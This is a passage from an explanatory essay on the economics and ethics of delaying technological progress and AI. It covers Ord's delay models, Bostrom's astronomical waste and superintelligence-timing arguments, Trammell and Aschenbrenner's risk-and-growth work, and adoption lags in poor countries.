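| One-year delay, fixed end | 100 | 81,100 | −900 |
| One-year delay, moving end | 101 | 82,100 | +100 |

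By year 100, both delayed paths have lost 900. If a delayed path ends a year later, the extra year at the final level adds 1,000, which is more than the 900 lost.

Ord thinks both kinds of ending are plausible. The Sun burning out, an asteroid or a supervolcano would end the path on a date that progress does not affect. A technology that destroys its inventors would end it at a certain stage of progress, whenever humanity got there. He puts premature exhaustion of resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence in this second group. The end need not be extinction. If a global totalitarian regime permanently made life worse than it is today, the cost of a delay would depend on whether it also postponed the start of that regime.

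### What an endless path hides

Without discounting, a one-year delay on the endless logistic path cost 900, the same as with a fixed end. That calculation compares the two paths up to the same date and then moves the date later without limit, so it never counts an extra year at the end. With a moving end, the delay gains 100 whether the path lasts a century or a million years, so lengthening the path never produces the cost of 900 found on the endless path.

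Ord compares the endless model to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with money from later ones. If progress comes a year earlier, the people alive in each year get what the next year's people would have had. When the years never end, everyone can take from the year after and no one loses. If there is a last year, the people alive in it bear the loss because they have no later year to take from.

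A delay reverses the scheme. The people in each year give up some improvement, and on a finite path whose end moves with the delay, the people in the added final year receive the offsetting gain. An endless path has no final year, so there are only losses.

### What discounting does

Discounting hides the difference too. With a moving end, the general formula for the cost of a shift still applies, provided that Y counts value only up to T. A fixed end costs more, because it also removes the D years after T that the delayed path would otherwise have had:

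extra cost of a fixed end ≈ D × y(T) × e^(−rT)

The further away the end is, the less this matters. The table gives the cost of the one-year delay in the example, where the end is a century away.

| Discount rate | Fixed end | Moving end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | −100 |
| 1% | 734 | 368 |
| 3% | 491 | 442 |
| 5% | 331 | 324 |

A rate of about 0.13% a year is enough to turn the gain in the moving-end case into a cost. If the end were 1,000 years away, the two columns would be almost identical even at a rate of 1%.

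At a 3% discount rate, the moving-end delay appears to cost 442, although it adds 100 to the undiscounted total. That cost comes entirely from giving later people less weight. Ord finds this a troubling reason to speed up progress, because it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". His objection applies to discounting welfare, not money.

### The final level and the length of the future

If the end date is fixed, the cost depends on the final level but not on how long the future lasts, as with a plateau. On the logistic path, a one-year delay costs 900 whether the end comes in year 100 or year one million.

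The length of the path affects the cost of a delay only if more time allows humanity to reach a higher level of output. The invented economy, which starts at 100 and adds 10 a year, reaches 1,100 by year 100 and 2,100 by year 200. A one-year delay would therefore cost about 1,000 if the path ended in year 100 and about 2,000 if it ended in year 200.

A delay can produce a gain if value declines before the end. If value fell to 50 per year by a fixed end date, the one-year delay would replace a year at 50 with a year at 100, a gain of 50. But the delay may not change when the decline happens. Ord models this case as a temporary shift, which lasts only until some date before the end. A temporary delay costs about D × (the level when the lag disappears − y0), so a delay that affects only the climb to a peak costs about D × (peak − y0), however low value falls later.

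### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a delay of this kind in which the peak is enormous. Stars are already burning with nobody to use their energy, so the universe is losing resources regardless of how fast humanity progresses. An advanced civilisation could use those resources to support a vast population, and each year of delay means one year less of that civilisation.

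The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10^23 could be alive at once. Bostrom concludes that each second of delay loses more than 10^13 potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated human minds, he puts the loss at roughly 10^29 lives per second.

A population of 10^23 is about 12 trillion times today's. If value is proportional to population, D × (peak − y0) for a one-year delay is about 12 trillion years of value at today's level. Bostrom says the argument still holds with some discounting, but it would not hold at ordinary market rates. At a 3% rate, even if this civilisation appeared in only 1,000 years, the present value of the loss would be about one year of value at today's level.

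Bostrom puts reducing the risk of extinction ahead of hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

The size of the loss depends on whether the resources disappear during the delay. Ord notes that value might come from a fixed stock of materials or energy in each place, and that a civilisation might store resources until it could use them more efficiently. If the stock shrank only when used, a delay would postpone the day it ran out, so the end of the path would move later too. Starlight, by contrast, escapes every year whether or not anyone collects it.

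### Whether the end moves by the full delay

For a delay to cost nothing, the end has to move almost as far as the rest of the path. Suppose that a delay of D years postpones the end by a fraction m of D:

cost ≈ D × ((1 − m) × y(T) − y0)

In the logistic example, the final level is ten times today's. A one-year delay costs 400 if the end of the path comes six months later, and it costs nothing if the end comes 90% of a year later. If the final level were 1,000 times today's, the end would have to come 99.9% of a year later for the delay to cost nothing.

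The same arithmetic applies when the kind of ending is uncertain. Ord points out that if final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to make advancing progress worthwhile on average. At the same odds, a delay breaks even. He considers this a promising way to defend progress but doesn't estimate the odds.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* develops that defence. It argues that civilisations which avoid destroying themselves probably spread further, last longer and govern themselves better, so worlds with a fixed end hold more value and should count for more in the decision. It also acknowledges that slowing down could still be better, for example if self-inflicted endings were 15 times as likely as fixed ones and worlds with a fixed end held only ten times as much value.

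The comparison should use how much a delay changes the value of each world, not each world's total value. If the end moves, a delay gains D × y0 however valuable that world is, and if the end is fixed, the loss depends on the final level. Odds of 15 to 1 in favour of a moving end put the chance of a fixed end at about 6%. A delay then has an expected loss if the final level is more than 16 times today's, and an expected gain if it is lower.

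A pause in AI is unlikely to delay every possible end of the growth path by the pause's full length. If AI would otherwise destroy humanity at a certain level of capability, delaying AI progress by a year postpones that catastrophe by a year. It would not postpone an asteroid impact, and the risks from nuclear weapons and research on dangerous viruses would continue during the delay.

### The risk of waiting

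A single end date leaves out the risk humanity faces in each year before it. Ord adds the qualification that advancing progress by a year could be valuable, even though all later dangers arrive sooner, if it lets humanity skip the risk it would have faced in that year. Equally, a pause could add a year of exposure to present dangers without removing any later ones.

Let h be the yearly risk of extinction during the pause, and let V be the expected value of the whole future from today, after allowing for later risks. During the pause humanity gets y0 a year for as long as it survives, and its chance of reaching the end of the pause is e^(−hD). If the delay leaves later dangers as they were at each stage of progress, the cost is:

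cost = (1 − e^(−hD)) × (V − y0/h)

This is the general formula with the risk h in place of the discount rate r. For a short delay, it is approximately D × (hV − y0), so a pause has a cost when hV, the risk times the value of the future, exceeds y0, the value of a year today.

The table shows the cost of a one-year pause, measured in years of value at today's level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose paper is discussed below, cite the lower risk as an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. They assume the higher one for human-made risk today.

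| Yearly risk during the pause | Future worth 100 years | Future worth 10,000 years | Future worth a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | −1.0 | −0.99 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.9 | 9 | 999 |

The left-hand column could describe a future that is ten times as good as the present but has a 10% risk of extinction each year. That future would last ten years on average, so staying in a safer present for another year would be a gain. If later technology makes the world safe for a very long time, as in the right-hand column, an extra year at a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction is a very large expected loss.

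The risk of waiting also greatly reduces the delay that Bostrom's argument can justify. A one-percentage-point reduction in later risk justifies 10 million years of delay only if waiting is safe. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk.

### Faster progress as a route to safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this to argue for faster technological progress. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is the area under a graph of yearly risk over time. A leap forward in technology removes part of that area, because humanity spends no time at the skipped levels.

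If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed. If it falls quickly enough, humanity may survive indefinitely, and faster progress makes that more likely by shortening the dangerous period. Acceleration doesn't make eventual catastrophe more likely in either case, even if it raises the yearly risk for a while.

The paper's fuller model gives a reason to expect the risk to fall. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and their future becomes more valuable, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The yearly risk rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich enough, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses usefulness, is greater than 1.

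In an illustrative simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%, and a ten-year leap forward raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill would add ten years of risk at 0.1% a year, or 1% in total, and lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 points. A permanent halt would eventually be fatal, because even a small constant risk accumulates without limit.

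These results concern whether catastrophe ever happens, not the total value of the future. Even if catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, a delay can give humanity more time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when γ is below 1, faster progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

They also assume that governments balance consumption against safety optimally, though they cite work arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to limit the danger. In that world, faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction, and no later period of greater caution offsets the added risk.

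### When change itself is the danger

The case for hurrying is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with them. To model this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Halving the speed doubles the time a given amount of progress takes and divides the yearly risk by 2^ζ, so the total risk over that period is multiplied by 2^(1 − ζ).

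If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference because each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives. Jones's model of AI risk uses this assumption. Halving the speed halves the risk if ζ is 2, but raises it by 41% if ζ is 0.5.

A one-year stop and two years at half speed produce the same D but can therefore affect safety differently. If ζ is 2, the stop leaves the total risk unchanged, because the same progress happens later at the same speed. Two years at half speed cover one year's normal progress with half the usual risk.

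In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of overall technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". In the 2024 version, they say that slowing particular technologies could reduce risk more than changing the pace of all technology.

It includes an example in which the risk depends on both technological progress and the passage of time. The yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls as safety improves over time, however fast the technology advances. Suppose the risk starts at 10% a year, the technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), and the safety factor falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is in years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is 81.9%. If the technology pauses for a year while safety keeps improving, the chance rises to 83.6%.

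A pause in AI could work this way if researchers used the time to make later systems safer, as Amodei proposes. Safety would then be a year further ahead at every later stage of AI development, so the pause would no longer be a pure shift.

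## Who bears the cost of a shift

How much a delay costs a person depends on when they die. An economy can eventually reach the level it would have had without the delay, but someone who dies before then never sees it. Each life has its own end date, which works like the fixed end in Ord's argument. For a short delay, a person who dies in year T loses:

cost to one person ≈ D × (y(T) − y0)

y(t) is the value of a year of life for an average person. For a longer delay, y(T) has to be the average of y(t) over the last D years of their life on the original path.

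### Three lives on one path

Suppose value per person follows the earlier logistic path from 100 to 1,000, and a ten-year delay moves its midpoint from year 20 to year 30.

| Person dies in year | Value of remaining life, original path | Value of remaining life, delayed path | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,040 | 1,003 | 37 | 4% |
| 25 | 7,285 | 2,788 | 4,497 | 62% |
| 60 | 41,999 | 33,002 | 8,997 | 21% |

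The first person dies before the transition on either path and loses the equivalent of about four months at today's level. The second would have lived for five years after the midpoint but now dies five years before it, and loses the equivalent of 45 years at today's level. The third loses twice as much as the second, but a much smaller share of what they would have had, because they still live 30 good years after the delayed midpoint.

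People not yet born can lose too. Someone born in year 25 who lives long past the transition loses about 4,500. That loss and the loss of the person who died that year add up to the whole cost, D × (K − y0). Anyone born after both paths have levelled off loses nothing.

These figures assume that the transition makes lives better but not longer. Suppose instead that it brings treatments for ageing, and that anyone alive at the midpoint lives for another 1,000 years. The first person still dies in year 10. The second would have received the treatments in year 20 but now dies before they arrive, and so loses almost 1,000 years. The third receives them on either path, but the delay moves both the treatments and this person's death ten years later. Only people who die between the original date and the delayed one lose years of life.

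### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and models this as a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. In his model, a successful launch lowers that chance to 1 in 1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today, while a failed launch kills everyone immediately.

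If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch. If a launch were certain to succeed, waiting a year would reduce each person's life expectancy by about 34 years, which is the 2.5% chance of dying during that year multiplied by the 1,360 extra years a launch would bring.

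Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Let m be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, σ the yearly rate at which the risk falls, and V the discounted value of life after a successful launch, measured in years of present life. If the risk is now p, waiting slightly longer has three effects, given here as yearly rates:

- People get the present life they live while waiting, worth 1.
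- The launch becomes safer, which is worth σ × p × V.
- Some people die first and the benefits come later, which costs (m + r) × (1 − p) × V.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the cost equals the two gains, which happens at a risk of:

p = (m + r − 1/V)/(m + r + σ)

Bostrom uses a 3% discount rate in most of his models, and in one of his main cases life after the launch is twice as good as life today. V is then about 65. The table uses his formulas to calculate the best delay, in years, for this case.

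| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 27 | 11 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 44 | 13 | 4.2 |

In the model, long delays are best only when the risk is very high and falls slowly. If the risk falls faster, the work is soon done. If it falls very slowly, waiting would hardly reduce a 50% risk, so it is best to launch immediately.

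For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years without discounting or any improvement in the quality of life. Discounting raises it to 11.3 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. Doubling the quality of life after the launch then lowers it to 6.7 years. An infinitely good life would lower it only to about 3.6 years, since people who want to reach that life also want the launch to succeed. If people value each additional year of life less than the one before, the delay rises from 6.7 years to a little over eight, using Bostrom's middle estimate of this effect.

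The constant 1 in 40 annual chance of dying makes waiting look worse than it is, because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year among eight billion people, but Bostrom gives the actual number as 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. With the actual death rate, the risk at which to launch in the 10% column falls from 25% to about 16%, and the best delay when the starting risk is 50% rises by three or four years.

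The best delay also differs from person to person. In the same case, someone with 10 years left to live would want to wait only three months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait more than eight years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the best delay.

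### A short pause late

In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone can build superintelligence and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. Progress would be fastest for the first weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, after which it would keep slowing.

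The table above shows why this favours a late pause. At a risk of 20%, waiting is not worthwhile if the risk falls by 10% a year, but a wait of almost two years is best if the risk falls by 50% a year. Bostrom sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and in some scenarios it is also best to hurry through the time before that, so that the fast safety progress starts sooner.

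Gan's main scenario favours an early pause because it rests on a different assumption about when safety research is most useful. Neither model provides evidence for its assumption.

Bostrom adds that tests of the finished system should influence the launch date. A developer could launch soon after a series of good results and wait longer after bad ones, which a fixed delay does not allow. He also warns that a badly run pause could become permanent or push development into secret or military projects. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

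### Objections to counting only existing people

Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model ignores everyone who might live in the future, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make future people central to debates about extinction. *Astronomical Waste* argued that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth millions of years of delay. The new model treats extinction as no worse than the early deaths of the people now alive.

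Bostrom has replied that he does not consider this the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse overall. He thinks it may be part of a sound view, and that it is useful to work out its consequences separately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, for later work. In a note introducing an online version of the paper, he says that this analysis "might never get done" and that other important factors would affect which date is best overall.

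The short delays depend heavily on giving future people no weight, because even a little concern for them makes the best delay considerably longer. One reader of the paper tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and without discounting, the best delay for existing people is 9.4 years, which leaves a 19% risk at launch. Giving up 10% of life expectancy allows a delay of nearly 20 years, which reduces the risk to about 6%.

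Haggstrom also argues that the model misrepresents the people it does count. He expects that most of them would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Many also care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This covers only living relatives, so it does not address the objection that people want humanity to continue.

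Haggstrom also objects that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks a developer should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Calculating life expectancy can't settle this, because nobody may have the right to take a gamble for other people, even if it benefits them on average.

Another critic compared the gamble with a policy that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. The simplest version of the model treats the two as equal, yet almost everyone would find the policy horrifying, even though it would leave survivors, unlike a lost gamble. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when the gamble raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the policy would produce very unequal outcomes.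 His replies defend the calculation but also confirm that life expectancy is a poor guide to what people should accept.

Several readers objected that superintelligence is not the only possible way to lengthen lives. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely they are. If mortality fell to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence, the best delay in the 50% case would rise from 6.7 years to about 14. The main results leave out this possibility, so their delays are too short for anyone who expects such treatments soon.

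In a model that counts only the living, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of safety progress brings the risk closer to that level. This answers a reader's objection that the recommended wait would be the same every year, so the launch would never come.

### Poor countries that follow at a lag

In Bostrom's model, everyone receives the benefits on the same day. In practice, new technologies usually reach poor countries later than rich ones. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note published by Coefficient Giving in August, models poor countries as following the richest economies at a fixed lag, written here as L.

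In the model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machines cost more to use in poor countries, where loans are expensive and electricity is unreliable, and lower wages make the people they would replace cheaper. As the cost of machines falls everywhere, firms in poor countries automate each task later than firms at the frontier, meaning the most advanced economies. The lag is:

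L = years for machine costs to halve × log2(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in poor countries and their cost halves every three years, L is about ten years. Latham-Proença checks this figure against a 2018 study by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight. He adds a few years to these lags because poor countries use new technologies less intensively after they arrive.

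In the central scenario, automation raises growth at the frontier from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. Poor countries start with growth of 2.5% and get the same 16-point increase ten years later. By year 25, their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been if they had adopted AI at the same time as the frontier.

The 18% growth rate comes from another model of a fully automated economy, and Latham-Proença calls his central result too fragile to take literally. If firms eventually automate only half of the work that people do now, growth reaches 7.7%, and the lag costs poor countries about 43% of their income instead of 80%.

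### What a delay at the frontier does to poor countries

If a pause delays automation at the frontier by D years and the lag stays the same, poor countries receive the increase in growth L + D years from now instead of L. Once it has fully arrived, their income is lower than it would have been without the pause by:

share of income lost = 1 − e^(−0.16 × D)

A country ten years behind the frontier loses 15% of its income from a one-year pause and 80% from a ten-year pause. Frontier countries lose the same shares ten years earlier. The pause therefore delays the income gap that the lag opens between rich and poor countries, but does not make it wider in the end.

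Poor countries lose less from a pause over a limited period, because less of the growth would have reached them by then. Over the first 25 years, a one-year pause lowers the total log income of someone at the frontier by about 2.5 units and that of someone in a poor country by about 0.9. After that, both lose the same 15% of income each year while the fast growth lasts. If the increase in growth eventually fades to nothing, both return to the path they would have followed without the pause, but poor countries do so later.

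The lag also changes who loses the most. In the earlier example, the person who died in year 25 lost 4,497 through a ten-year pause. Someone who also dies in year 25, but in a country ten years behind on the same path, would lose only about 280, because the transition would not have reached them in time even without the pause. In poor countries, the heaviest losses fall on people who would have died between years 30 and 40.

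Poor people have less reason to want an earlier launch than Bostrom argues, because a successful launch would take ten years to benefit people in poor countries, while a failed one would kill people everywhere immediately. Adding that lag to his model raises the best delay for them from 6.7 years to about 8.4 in the 50% case, if nothing else about their lives differs. Their higher mortality and lower quality of life would still favour an earlier launch.

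Only the sum of the adoption lag and the length of the pause, L + D, matters to poor countries, so faster adoption could make up for a pause. To shorten the lag by one year, the cost disadvantage would have to fall by about a fifth, from ten times to eight. Cheaper loans, more reliable electricity and better training could all help.

### What would break the fixed lag

The lag, L, would be longer if machine costs fell more slowly. If they halved every six years instead of every three, L would double from ten years to 20. A permanent slowdown of AI would therefore hurt poor countries both by delaying the frontier and by leaving them further behind it. If machine costs stopped falling only temporarily, the delay would be the same for every country.

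A pause could also shorten the lag. If companies stopped training new models but existing systems kept getting cheaper, firms in poor countries could continue adopting them. A limit on the supply of chips could lengthen it, because buyers in high-wage countries could outbid everyone else for the available chips.

The model assumes that poor countries eventually automate the same share of work and receive the same increase in growth. But Comin and Mestieri found that, on average, non-Western countries use technologies only 47% as intensively as Western ones. If that shortfall lasted, poor countries would start later and also gain less growth in the end, and no value of L could represent their path. The kind of work matters too, since farming and mining involve more physical tasks, which may be harder to automate than office work.

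Latham-Proença leaves out trade, migration and the ownership of AI, any of which could narrow or widen the gap. Firms might adopt AI faster than they adopted tractors or telephones if the profits were very large, though profits would not help where electricity or skilled workers were scarce. Past adoption lags are therefore a reasonable starting point for an ordinary new product, but weaker evidence for one that raises growth to 18% a year.
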